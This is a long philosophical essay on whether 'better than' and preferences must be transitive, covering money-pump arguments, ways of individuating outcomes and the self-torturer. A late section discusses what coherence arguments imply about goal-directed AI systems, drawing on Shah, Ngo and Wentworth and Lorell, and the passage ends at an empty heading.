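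We can often describe the same cycle using either changing or fixed values. On Temkin's view, cycles in some principles about future people arise because an outcome's value changes with the alternative it is compared with, but Muñoz shows how to explain them with fixed values. Suppose world A contains Alan with a welfare of 10 and Chico with 5, world B contains Alan with 5 and Betty with 20, and world C contains Betty with 5 and Chico with 20. On one principle, a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring anyone who exists in only one of the two worlds. A is then better than B because of Alan, B is better than C because of Betty, and C is better than A because of Chico. Each person's welfare in each world stays the same throughout, and the cycle arises because each comparison counts a different person's welfare.

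Muñoz also shows how to do the reverse. We can give the winner of each pair a value of 1 and the loser a value of 0, with these values holding only relative to that pair. This applies the tagging construction to values. To choose between the two descriptions, Muñoz proposes that a theory should include one dimension of value for each genuine way in which things can be good. Having a short commute is one such way, but having a value of 1 relative to flat C isn't. By this test, the flat hunter's cycle comes from her rule, not from changes in the flats. Muñoz acknowledges that Broome would see no real difference between two theories that agree about which things are at least as good as which others.

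Handfield argues that the Essentially Comparative View doesn't threaten transitivity either. If an outcome's value depends on the available options, we should say which options are available whenever we call one outcome better than another. Suppose that when only the two outcomes being compared are available, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. These judgements concern three different sets of options, so they don't violate transitivity within any one set. To get a violation, Temkin needs a stronger principle that lets us combine judgements from different sets.

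Handfield thinks that this stronger principle requires too much. If A is better than B when they are the only options, but B is best when a third is added, it doesn't follow that an outcome can be both better and worse than another, because the two comparisons are made on different menus. Handfield says that transitivity, too, should be applied with the menu held fixed. On each menu, it still guarantees at least one option that isn't worse than any other.

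This is a good answer to cycles like Maurice's, but it doesn't help the flat hunter if she applies her rule to all three flats at once, because each flat is still worse than another on the same menu. She could instead say that the flats are incommensurable, so that none of them is better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. Handfield suggests that incommensurability is less objectionable than intransitivity, since many philosophers already accept it. But Dorr and colleagues argue that the logic of comparatives rules out incommensurability too. They think that if two flats each have some degree of goodness, one must be at least as good as the other.

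### Andreou's rational cycles

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou argues that the self-torturer's preferences can be rational and that his mistake would be to act on them every week. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, explains that Andreou adds a second kind of attitude, which sorts outcomes into categories such as "great", "good" and "terrible". The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single turn of the dial clearly moves him into a worse category, but a long series of turns does. Andreou holds that rationality applies to the series as well as to each choice. The self-torturer must not end up in a worse category than he could have reached, so at some point he must refuse a turn that he would prefer to take.

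Thoma agrees that rationality could apply to a series of choices but doubts that Andreou needs the categories. Thoma applies the Uncovered-Choice Rule to all the settings where the self-torturer could end up. The rule then excludes a setting if he prefers another both to it and to everything he ranks below it. Suppose, for example, that he prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 300 apart, and the lower one otherwise. He then prefers 1000 only to the settings from 700 to 999. He prefers 0 to all of these and to 1000, so the rule excludes 1000. It excludes every other setting above 600 in the same way.

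The rule permits him to stop at any setting from 0 to 600, so it keeps him out of the worst pain but doesn't determine where he should stop. It also requires him to refuse setting 601 when he reaches 600, although he prefers 601. Like Andreou, Thoma can therefore allow cyclic preferences only by denying that a rational person always chooses the option they prefer of the two in front of them.

Thoma also doubts, more fundamentally, that preferences should settle the matter. When people face a hard choice, they usually start from attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain and more money. They form a preference between whole options only after weighing these features, and they can weigh them badly. If so, whether someone is rational ultimately depends on the attitudes, not the preferences. The same applies to Andreou's categories, since people can also be wrong when they judge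 a whole outcome to be "good" or "great". On this view, we should ask whether the self-torturer's 1,001 preferences reflect what he cares about. They might if a difference in pain matters to him only when he can feel it, but they don't if his concerns about pain and money add up to a single total.

### Whether transitivity is substantive here

To satisfy transitivity, the self-torturer has to give up at least one of his 1,001 preferences, and someone who accepts Rachels's premises has to give up at least one of 26 judgements. Describing the outcomes more fully doesn't remove the cycle unless they care about something that the description left out. Transitivity doesn't determine which preference or judgement they should give up.

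Dorr and colleagues call transitivity a truth of logic, but they deny that disputes about logic must be empty, and they agree with Temkin that views on which "better than" is intransitive are substantive moral positions. They also grant that Rachels and Temkin fully understand what they are saying. Anyone who accepts transitivity has to accept something surprising about pain. Either enough mild pain is at least as bad as a year of agony, or at some point in the series a pain that is only slightly weaker and lasts a hundred times as long is no worse than the pain before it.

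## The money pump and the descriptions it needs

According to the money-pump argument, someone could use the flat hunter's cyclic preferences to take her money, or anything else she values, and give her nothing in return. If the argument works, she has a practical reason to avoid such preferences, whatever the logic of "better than" turns out to be. Whether it works depends partly on how we describe the things she trades.

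### The department head's offers

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) first told the story of the academic with three contracts in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and they credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A cynical department head notices that a certain Mr S. prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and sells it to him for $25. Mr S. then pays another $25 for the full professorship. The department head remembers that Mr S. prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, and can sell him that post too.

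The same paper contains an early case of redescription. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at a later time. Davidson and colleagues say that x at the earlier time and x at the later time are different alternatives, so there is no cycle. But by the same reasoning, Mr S. would have no cycle either, because he also makes his choices one after another. They therefore suggest treating a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, and a single choice only as evidence of it.

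Later versions of the pump are more precise. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the academic starts with the full professorship, A. Write A− for the full professorship minus a small bribe. She still prefers A− to the associate professorship, B, and she prefers the assistant professorship, C, to A−. She gets up to three offers:

1. She may swap A for C.
2. If she accepts, she may swap C for B.
3. If she accepts again, she may swap B for A−.

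If she considers each offer as though it were the only one, she accepts all three and ends up with A−. She could have kept A by refusing the first.

This shows little if the exploiter knows more than she does, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. So suppose she knows about all three offers from the start. She can then use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. At the third offer she would hold B and swap it for A−. So accepting the second offer leads to A−, while refusing it leaves her with C, and she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves her with A, so she accepts. She becomes an assistant professor on $6,000 and pays nothing.

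### Pumps that work on people who look ahead

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that foresight doesn't defeat the argument if the exploiter is persistent, though many philosophers had concluded that it does. In his version, an offer that the academic refuses comes back at the next stage, and there are three stages whatever she does. She would accept at the last stage, because nothing follows and the offer is always for something she prefers to what she has. If she expects to accept every later offer, refusing one now only leaves her a step further back in the cycle. For example, if she refused the first offer, she would end up with B, but accepting it leads to A−, which she prefers. So she accepts all three offers and pays for A. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of stages, as long as the payments never become large enough to reverse her preferences.

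The weakness of this pump is that the academic has to trust herself to choose rationally even after she has made a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the other two and be stuck with C, but if she refused it, she would accept the other two and get B. Then she should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would be a mistake, so the foolish behaviour she predicts would happen only after a mistake, and it is hard to say that rationality forbids her to predict it.

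Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. The academic again starts with A, but this time every trade she accepts ends the process. The exploiter first offers to leave her alone with A in return for a small payment. If she refuses, he offers her B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. The table works backwards from the last offer:

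| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accepts, since C ≻ A |
| Second | B | C, through the third offer | Accepts, since B ≻ C |
| First | A− | B, through the second offer | Accepts, since A− ≻ B |

She pays immediately and keeps her professorship. She could have kept it without paying by refusing three times, but she knows that she wouldn't.

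This argument doesn't require her to trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having made a mistake. She would then accept C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B at the second offer was a mistake. She therefore can't reach the third offer without having made one. Now suppose that refusing the first offer isn't a mistake. She would then choose rationally at the second offer and take B. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer was a mistake.

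The pump also works on longer cycles, including that of Quinn's self-torturer, whose cycle remains even when the outcomes are described more fully. Suppose his device is off and the exploiter asks for a small fee to leave it off for good. If he refuses, the exploiter will offer him setting 1000 with its $10 million, then, if he declines, setting 999 with slightly less money, and so on down to setting 1. He would accept setting 1 at the last offer, since he can't feel it. He would therefore accept setting 2 at the offer before, and by the same reasoning he would accept setting 1000 at the first offer. So he pays the fee to avoid setting 1000, even though he could keep the device off for free by refusing every offer.

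Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series of offers until the first payment is just over a million dollars. This requires about a hundred million offers, one cent apart, and an agent whose preferences stay the same however much money is at stake. An academic on $5,000 a year would hardly meet that condition, but the argument holds even so, because one cent is already too much to pay for something she could have had for nothing. *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the appeal to foresight differently, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified pump.

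### Paying a little for a little

For the Upfront Money Pump to work, the academic's cycle isn't enough. The argument also needs four assumptions about what she is choosing between:

- A slightly worse version of A is still better than B.
- What she pays does not come back to her.
- The offers she has refused make no difference to how much she likes A, B or C.
- At each choice, only the outcomes she can still reach matter.

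An agent could violate the first assumption by refusing to pay for any exchange. Gustafsson replies that someone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some loss, perhaps a tiny one, that she would accept to get A. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of winning that coin from her.

Filipović objects that this assumption makes preferences continuous, and that we have no reason to accept it unless we already want preferences to form an ordering. But the assumption is weaker than the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, and agents with cycles can easily satisfy it. The academic's cycle, for example, depends on her willingness to give up some pay for a higher rank.

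The flat hunter is a harder case. She prefers whichever flat is better on more attributes, and flat A beats flat C on commute and view but loses on size. If the exploiter charges her a cent extra for A, C also wins on price, so the flats tie at two attributes each and she no longer prefers A. But the loss doesn't have to be money. If the exploiter instead lengthens A's commute from five minutes to six, A still beats C on commute and view, so she accepts the extra minute when the alternative is C. If the exploiter then has C and B to offer her, in that order, she ends up with a six-minute commute when she could have had a five-minute one.

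### Going round without losing anything

The second assumption is that the payment doesn't come back. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist blames this fact about the world for any harm in going round a cycle. The post adds a fourth step to the circuit of three one-dollar payments, in which three dollars appear by magic and return the agent to its original state. The agent can then go round forever, and nothing it cares about ever gets worse. Without the fourth step, each circuit brings the agent back to where it started, but with three dollars less.

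nostalgebraist also argues that only an agent that can't plan would follow the corkscrew down. Such an agent moves whenever the next state is better than the present one, and otherwise stays put. This policy fails even when there is no cycle. Suppose the agent likes C best, then A, then B, and can reach C only by going through B. It will stay in A for ever, because the first step makes things worse. So if the agent loses money on the corkscrew, we should perhaps blame its inability to plan and not its cyclic preferences.

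This is a good objection to the pump in which the academic accepts every trade without thinking ahead, but not to the Upfront Money Pump, where she pays because she has thought ahead. There she makes a single payment, without going round a circle, and ends up in a full state, A−, that she likes less than A, another full state that was available. nostalgebraist could reply that a competent planner would refuse all three offers. But then, at the last offer, she would have to turn down C and keep A, although she prefers C.

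The loss still depends on circumstances. If a stranger refunded every payment, the academic would lose nothing. Gustafsson allows for this by assuming that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. fbacus notes that some defenders of the argument don't care whether anyone is ever exploited, because they take the mere possibility as a sign that the preferences are inconsistent. Readers who see the pump only as a practical warning have less to worry about, since they can check whether there are any exploiters around.

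### Tickets for next Monday

fbacus uses tickets to show how someone could trade outcomes back and forth even if outcomes are histories, which happen only once. For next Monday, the shirt wearer prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. Today she holds a ticket for the red shirt. She swaps it for a yellow ticket, swaps that for a green one, and then pays a dollar to swap the green ticket for the original red one. On Monday she wears red, as she would have without trading, but she has a dollar less.

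Unlike the person who pays to change shirts every Saturday and Monday, the ticket holder gets nothing for her money, because she never wears the yellow shirt or the green one. She keeps returning to the same claim on a future event, which happens only once. The description includes everything she cares about from the start, namely the colour of Monday's shirt and her money.

In fbacus's version, the ticket holder doesn't look ahead, but we can combine the tickets with the Upfront Money Pump. The exploiter asks for a dollar to let her keep the red ticket. If she refuses, he will offer her green for red, and if she refuses again, yellow for red. She would take yellow at the last offer and green at the one before. She prefers red minus a dollar to green, so she pays. fbacus suggests that tickets would work even on someone who enjoys paying to go round a circuit. We could let this person choose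 whether to go round it during some future period, and exploit any cycle in their preferences about that.

Another commenter on the post gives an example in which the agent knows the rules but not how many offers will come. A customer with cyclic preferences among three pizzas has ordered one of them. The waiter rolls a die. If it lands on six, the customer can change the order for a dollar, and the waiter rolls again. On any other number, the kitchen makes the pizza. Each offer will probably be the last, so the customer keeps accepting. The chance of three sixes in a row is 1 in 216, and after the third the customer has paid three dollars to return to the original order. This loss is much less certain than the academic's. The example also assumes that the customer's cycle carries over to gambles between pizzas.

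### Minding what one has refused

The third assumption fails for some people with good reasons. One example is the academic who would find it humiliating to become an assistant professor after turning down an associate professorship. At the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump, she has already turned one down, so she would keep A instead of taking C. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with A, which she prefers to B, so she would refuse. At the first offer, she can see that she will keep A anyway, so she doesn't pay. The pump doesn't work on her because her preferences over full states are not cyclic.

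An academic whose preferences really are cyclic could try something similar. She might distinguish getting A− when nobody offered her anything better from getting A− when she could have kept A for free. She prefers the first to B, but prefers B to the second because she hates being exploited. With these preferences, she refuses the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump, accepts the second, and becomes an associate professor without paying anyone.

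Under Gustafsson's principle for dividing outcomes, she may treat the two versions of A− as different only if it can be rational for her not to be indifferent between them. He argues that it can't be, because the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. In the pump with three successive trades, she has already given up A by the time she can swap B for A−. She can no longer get A for free, so having had that chance shouldn't affect her choice between B and A−.

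At the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump, however, she still has A and hasn't lost anything. Gustafsson replies that she should look at what would happen if she refused. She would then be safe from being pumped, so her hatred of exploitation would no longer affect her choices, and she would take B. She knows this in advance, so she can't expect to keep A for free and should treat it as already lost.

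This reply is in some tension with the original charge. The academic is supposed to be irrational because she could have kept A for free, but according to the reply, she can't reasonably mind this, because she was never going to keep it. Gustafsson answers that her payment is reasonable given her preferences, and that the preferences are at fault because nothing else stops her from keeping A. That is consistent, but it assumes that minding exploitation for its own sake is irrational. Many people would rather lose something than pay a racketeer to leave it alone, and this isn't obviously less reasonable than minding a humiliating job title.

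If she only minds handing money to a racketeer, the exploiter can instead make A worse in some other way, as with the flat hunter's commute. Only a dislike of being pumped, whatever form the loss takes, protects her from every version of the pump.

### Sticking to a plan

The academic could also reject the fourth assumption, that only the outcomes she can still reach matter. The philosopher Edward McClennen recommends resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. If she plans to refuse all three offers and does so, she keeps A.

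The difficulty comes at the third offer, where she prefers C to A. Gustafsson considers several ways a resolute person might still keep A. She could choose A while preferring C, but he thinks this is irrational, because the descriptions of A and C already include everything she cares about. She could stop preferring C when she adopts the plan. That would save her money, but only because she had given up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show she should do. Or she could make herself unable to break the plan, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast. The original problem doesn't include this option, and if it did, the exploiter could make it too expensive to use.

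She might also care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. He adds that even when she made the plan, she would have preferred to end up with C rather than A.

These replies are convincing if rational people always take whichever of two final outcomes they prefer. Andreou and Thoma deny this. They think the self-torturer should at some point refuse a higher setting that he prefers, and anyone who agrees with them can say that the academic should refuse C. The pump can't show that Andreou is wrong to allow cyclic preferences, because it depends on a rule of choice that she rejects.

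The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a related policy, which he calls self-regulation. As *Money-Pump Arguments* describes it, the agent avoids, where possible, any option that could lead through permitted choices to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from the full list. The academic wouldn't pick A− from a list that also contained A, B and C, so she refuses to pay, which protects her from the exploiter. Gustafsson answers that refusing still leads to B, which she likes less than A−.

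Rabinowicz accepts that a person with cyclic preferences is exploitable but doubts that this alone shows her to be irrational. He compares her to someone who expects a brainwashing to make her too sceptical about some claim. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will come to give the claim a probability of 1/2, and that if this happens the right probability will be 3/4. A bookmaker makes her these offers:

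- For 1 unit, she can buy a bet that pays 5 if she becomes sceptical.
- For 15, she can buy a bet that pays 20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if she doesn't become sceptical.
- If she does become sceptical, the bookmaker will buy the second bet back for 10.

Each offer looks fair to her when she gets it. If she doesn't become sceptical, she loses 1 on the first bet. If she does, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second, so she is again down by 1. If she also gets a small reward for each bet, she will take them all even if she foresees the loss, provided the bookmaker will make the last offer whatever she does. But it seems reasonable for her to distrust a brainwashed version of herself.

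Rabinowicz admits that the academic doesn't expect her judgement to get worse. He therefore also compares a person at different times to a married couple who share their property. Suppose the wife ranks y first, then x, then z, while her husband likes z more than y. An exploiter can get the wife to trade x for y, the husband to trade y for z, and the wife to trade z for x. The couple has then paid to end up with x again, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. On this view, a person who can't control her own later choices may be unfortunate without being irrational.

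The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the spouses lose money by disagreeing and each can blame the other. Gustafsson points out, in reply to a similar defence, that the person in a money pump has the same preferences at every stage. The academic who pays at the first offer has the same preferences as the one who would take B at the second, so the conflict must lie within those preferences.

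### Maurice and the stolen shirt

Maurice's ranking of four outcomes has no cycle, but an exploiter can apparently money-pump him too. In a version that Filipović describes, Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays to change it for a trip to Rome, and then pays again to stay at home. When the exploiter offers him the mountaineering trip again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the trip he had at the start.

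Broome replied that this is unfair to Maurice. In a passage that Filipović quotes, he compares the exploiter to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and then sells it back to him. To illustrate with the numbers from Mamou's version of the example, mountaineering is worth 2 to Maurice, Rome 3, and staying at home having refused Rome 4. When the exploiter offers him the mountains again, staying at home becomes staying at home having refused mountaineering, which is worth 1. Maurice then pays to return to mountaineering. Each of his payments buys an improvement, and the exploiter causes his only loss apart from the money. People with transitive preferences can lose money in the same way.

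Filipović objects that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, because he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that if transitivity has any practical point, it should protect people from this kind of trade. But superior knowledge is only one kind of unfair advantage. A thief, for example, doesn't need to know more than the victim. The exploiter's advantage is that he can make Maurice's weekend worse just by speaking to him.

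Maurice can also avoid the money pump by looking ahead. If he knows the mountain offer is coming, he can predict that giving up Rome for home would end in the mountains. He prefers Rome to the mountains, so he makes only the first trade and pays once, for something he likes better than what he had.

The Upfront Money Pump doesn't show that Maurice is irrational either. Suppose he is at home, and the exploiter asks for a euro in return for making no further offers. If Maurice refuses, he will be offered Rome, and if he refuses that, the mountains. He would accept the mountains to avoid being a coward, so he would accept Rome to avoid the mountains. If he doesn't think it cowardly to pay the euro, he pays it and stays at home. He hasn't paid for something he could have had for nothing, because refusing all three offers would have given him a weekend at home as a coward, which he likes least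 of all. If he does think it cowardly to pay, he keeps his euro and goes to Rome.

### Whether the pump settles how to describe outcomes

Filipović concludes from cases like Maurice's that money pumps work only if we describe outcomes coarsely, as commodities that people can exchange. We can't trade outcomes that are described more finely, but under the coarse description the argument implies that Maurice is irrational, when he seems rational. Filipović argues that we have to decide how to describe outcomes before we can use a pump to defend transitivity, so the pump can't help us choose a description.

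The first part of this is too strong, because an outcome can be both tradable and fully described. The ticket holder cares about the colour of Monday's shirt and about her money, so "a red shirt on Monday and a dollar less" is a full state for her, although it leaves out most of the history of the world. The flat hunter's and the self-torturer's outcomes are full states in this sense too. They are tradable because these people don't care what they have refused. The pump works only on agents like this, and they are often the ones whose preferences remain cyclic when outcomes are described more fully.

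The charge of circularity is harder to answer, as Herb's case shows. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Suppose he holds Fiat shares and faces the Upfront Money Pump, with Renault as the second offer and Volkswagen as the third. He pays to keep his shares. If we object that he could have kept them for free, he can copy Maurice's defence. Had he refused every offer, he would have held Fiat shares after turning down Volkswagen, which he hates. He paid to hold Fiat shares without having turned down Volkswagen, and he could not have got that for free.

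We can reject this defence by saying that Herb isn't justified in treating the two Fiat outcomes as different. But then that judgement, not the pump, distinguishes him from Maurice. Gustafsson accepts that the argument needs a principle for distinguishing outcomes, and he supplies one independently of the pump. When an agent draws no such distinctions, as with the ticket holder, the argument doesn't need the principle and isn't circular.

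Filipović adds that the pump assumes people always try to get what they prefer most. Herb could instead take the first acceptable option, as Simon's theory of satisficing allows. Whether he then avoids being pumped depends on which option he considers first. If he starts with the shares he already has, he keeps them and pays nothing. If he starts with the exploiter's first offer, Fiat shares for a small fee, and finds it acceptable, he pays the fee.

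The money pump also can't exploit some of the cycles that transitivity forbids. If Maurice would rather go mountaineering than stay at home having refused Rome, his preferences over full states form a cycle, but no direct offer can consist of exactly those two outcomes. The exploiter could try selling him tickets that determine which choice he faces next weekend. But if Maurice also minds using a ticket to avoid the mountains, he violates transitivity and nobody can use the cycle to take his money.

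## Agents that plan: preferences over histories and over final states

The academic in the Upfront Money Pump pays at the first offer because of where the later offers would lead. In general, what an agent in A does next depends on which moves are possible and what they lead to, as well as on its preference for C over A.

*A confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that can get from A to C, its favourite state, only through B, its least favourite. If it plans ahead, it moves to B. We can describe its preferences in two ways. In the first, "the agent prefers A to B" means that it would choose A over B if nothing happened afterwards. Its preferences then don't depend on which moves are possible, and a planner will sometimes move to a state it likes less. In the second, the agent prefers whichever state it moves to after planning, so we would have to say that it prefers B to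 A.

nostalgebraist favours the first description. On the second, a person who thinks of a clever plan with several steps has changed her preferences about every step, and we can no longer tell what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. The second description can also hide a cycle. Someone whose one-off choices run in a circle may see that three trades would cost her three dollars, and stay where she is. If we go by her moves alone, we find no cycle.

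### Reward, transitions, value and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, distinguishes between reward, transitions, value and policy. The reward measures how good it is to be in a state, however the agent got there. The transitions are the possible moves. The value of a state measures how good the agent's prospects are from there, given the transitions. The policy is what the agent does.

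Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 3. At each step, the agent receives the reward for the state it moves to or stays in, and each reward counts for 90% as much as it would one step earlier. If the agent stays in A forever, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If it goes to B, then moves to C and stays there, it gets 0 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which adds up to 27. The table also shows what happens if there is no way out of B.

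| State | Reward | Value if B leads to C | Value if B is a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 27 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 30 |

A has a higher reward than B whether or not B leads to C. B has a higher value than A if it leads to C, and a lower value if it doesn't. These values also depend on the agent's patience. If each reward counted for less than a third as much as the same reward one step earlier, the agent would stay in A even though it could reach C.

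This framework can't represent a cycle of preferences among states, because the reward is a number. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which derives a reward function from axioms about preference, makes the assumption of no cycles explicit in its first axiom. That axiom includes asymmetry, which forbids preferring each of two things to the other, and negative transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers neither X to Y nor Y to Z doesn't prefer X to Z. Together these conditions are equivalent to completeness and the textbook version of transitivity. The agent ranks combinations of a starting state and a complete plan of action, and lotteries over such combinations, rather than states alone.

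An agent with a numerical reward can travel in circles. Suppose it receives 1 for each move from A to B, B to C or C to A, and 0 for any other move. Its best policy is to cycle through A, B and C forever. Its preferences over histories are still transitive, like those of the traveller who wants to tour three American cities endlessly.

### Every policy is the best one for some utility function

The same trick works for any behaviour. A policy, in the most general sense, takes everything that has happened so far and picks an action. Choose any policy π, however foolish, and define a utility function on histories:

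u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to produce a history with a utility of 1, even if chance affects what happens, because u depends only on whether the agent's actions match π. No history has a utility above 1, so π is optimal. A policy that might depart from π does worse, since it risks a utility of 0.

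The function sorts histories into two classes and ranks one above the other, so the preferences it represents are complete and transitive. It makes a whole course of action consistent with transitive preferences, as the tags did for single choices. For example, an agent that pays three dollars to go from A to B to C and back to A, then repeats the cycle, maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does exactly that.

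Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) contains a slightly different version, in which the agent earns a point every time its action matches the policy. This gives the same result if the history never ends. But if the policy would have a robot walk off a cliff on the second day, the robot could collect more points by disobeying once and surviving to obey on many later days. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this problem.

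### The argument about capable AI systems

Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction against an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by Katja Grace, breaks the argument into three steps. First, whatever an agent cares about, it does best by assigning consistent numbers, called utilities, to those things and maximizing the expected total. Second, maximizing expected utility is much the same as pursuing a goal. Third, a highly intelligent system that pursues a goal is dangerous if its goal differs from ours, because it will probably be better at achieving its goal than we are at achieving ours.

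*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends a version of the first step. If a machine far more intelligent than we are still has some circular preferences, because avoiding them would take too much computation, we won't be able to see them. It may therefore make sense to treat the machine as if its preferences were coherent.

Shah accepts that such a machine would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, but objects that everything else does too. A robot that only twitches maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches. It has no goal in any ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit it. Since this robot isn't dangerous, maximizing some utility function isn't enough to make a system dangerous.

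The objection also applies to the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function would at worst hurt his toe. The claim is more plausible for a simple goal that leaves out something important, but coherence doesn't imply that a system has a simple goal. Shah thinks people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, but he argues that this would follow from what people want to build, not from a theorem.

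In 2019 another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, asked what it would mean for an agent's behaviour over time to be incoherent. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences are cyclic if they are over momentary states, but need not be cyclic if they are over histories.

Ngo thinks momentary states are too narrow to capture many reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to show whether she succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied if he played only the last note and falsely believed he had played the rest. Both have preferences over histories.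 But if we allow such preferences and observe only an agent's actions, no sequence of actions is incoherent.

Momentary states don't solve the problem either, according to Ngo, because nobody returns to exactly the same one. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the second offer is of an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. We usually ignore such differences, but the axioms allow an agent to care about them enormously. Broome's and Gustafsson's principles for individuating outcomes are meant to solve this difficulty. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor way to predict what real systems will do.

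Shah's and Ngo's arguments are about behaviour. They don't show that transitivity places no constraint on attitudes, since we could still ask the traveller to compare histories that no single choice could offer. But someone who wants to predict a machine's behaviour only from the fact that it is intelligent knows nothing about such attitudes.

The theoretical argument is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes an agent as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility over trajectories (histories). One reason it gives to expect this behavior is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that preferences satisfying four axioms, including transitivity, can be represented by expected utility. The introduction calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. The policy construction raises a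 separate problem, because even with unlimited computing power, any policy maximizes expected utility for some utility function over whole trajectories. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) agrees with Shah on one point, that coherence does not settle whether a system's objectives are good, since a model can satisfy the axioms while pursuing misaligned objectives.

### Values that attach only to the end

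Transitivity constrains behaviour more if we decide in advance what the agent may care about. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assumes that the agent cares only about the final state. Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step, the agent's action depends only on the current state and the time, and it fully determines the next state. The agent gets no reward along the way, but each final state s has a value v(s), and the agent wants to end in the best one it can reach.

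We can then work backwards. Write V(s, t) for the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t:

V(s, T) = v(s)

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can move to from s

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest V. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in that trivial case, namely those whose choices, taken together, lead in a circle through all the final states.

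Maurice's weekends are a small example. There are three starting points, one for each pair of offers, and three final states: home (H), Rome (R) and the mountains (M). Each final state records only where he is. From the first starting point, he can reach H or R, and he goes to H. From the second, he can reach R or M, and he goes to R. From the third, he can reach M or H, and he goes to M. If this policy is optimal, then:

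v(H) ≥ v(R) ≥ v(M) ≥ v(H)

All three values must therefore be equal. If Maurice cares only about where he ends up, his policy makes sense only if he is indifferent among the three outcomes.

When there are more steps, the agent's choices between intermediate states also constrain the values of the final states. Suppose that from one state the agent moves to p when it could have moved to q, and that from another state, at the same time step, it does the reverse. If the policy is optimal, V(p, t) and V(q, t) must be equal. These are the values of the final states the agent reaches from p and q, so those final states must be equally good. Together, such equations may imply that all final states are equally good.

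Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Wherever it starts, it passes up every other final state, so each final state must be at least as good as all the others.

This result requires no exploiter or trades, but it does require that the agent receive no reward along the way. Otherwise we could reward whatever it does, as in the policy construction. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to physics. With electric charges in the right places, we can produce any electric field, but in a region without charges only some fields are possible. Similarly, we can draw conclusions about an agent's behaviour during periods that it doesn't care about for their own sake. In a comment, Wentworth accepts that the result would extend to goals that concern several moments, if there is enough time without reward between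 them.

The theorem is weaker than it may look, in three ways. First, it requires a cycle that includes every final state. Suppose Maurice's weekend could also end in hospital, and that he never chooses this when he can avoid it. His policy is then optimal if home, Rome and the mountains are worth 1 each and hospital is worth 0. The cycle still forces a tie among the first three, but the values are no longer uniform.

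Second, small mistakes can add up over a long cycle to a large difference in value between two of its outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If each of Maurice's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, his three values can differ by up to 2ε. For a cycle of 1,001 outcomes, like that of Quinn's self-torturer, the difference can reach 1,000ε.

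Third, the theorem starts from numerical values. A commenter on the post objects that this assumes most of what coherence theorems usually try to prove, since they start from preferences and derive the numbers. The objection is right if we want an argument for transitivity. Preferring H to R, R to M and M to H would explain Maurice's choices, and the theorem gives someone with those preferences no reason to change them. It shows only that complete indifference is the one transitive ranking of the three places that explains the choices.

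### When paths never merge

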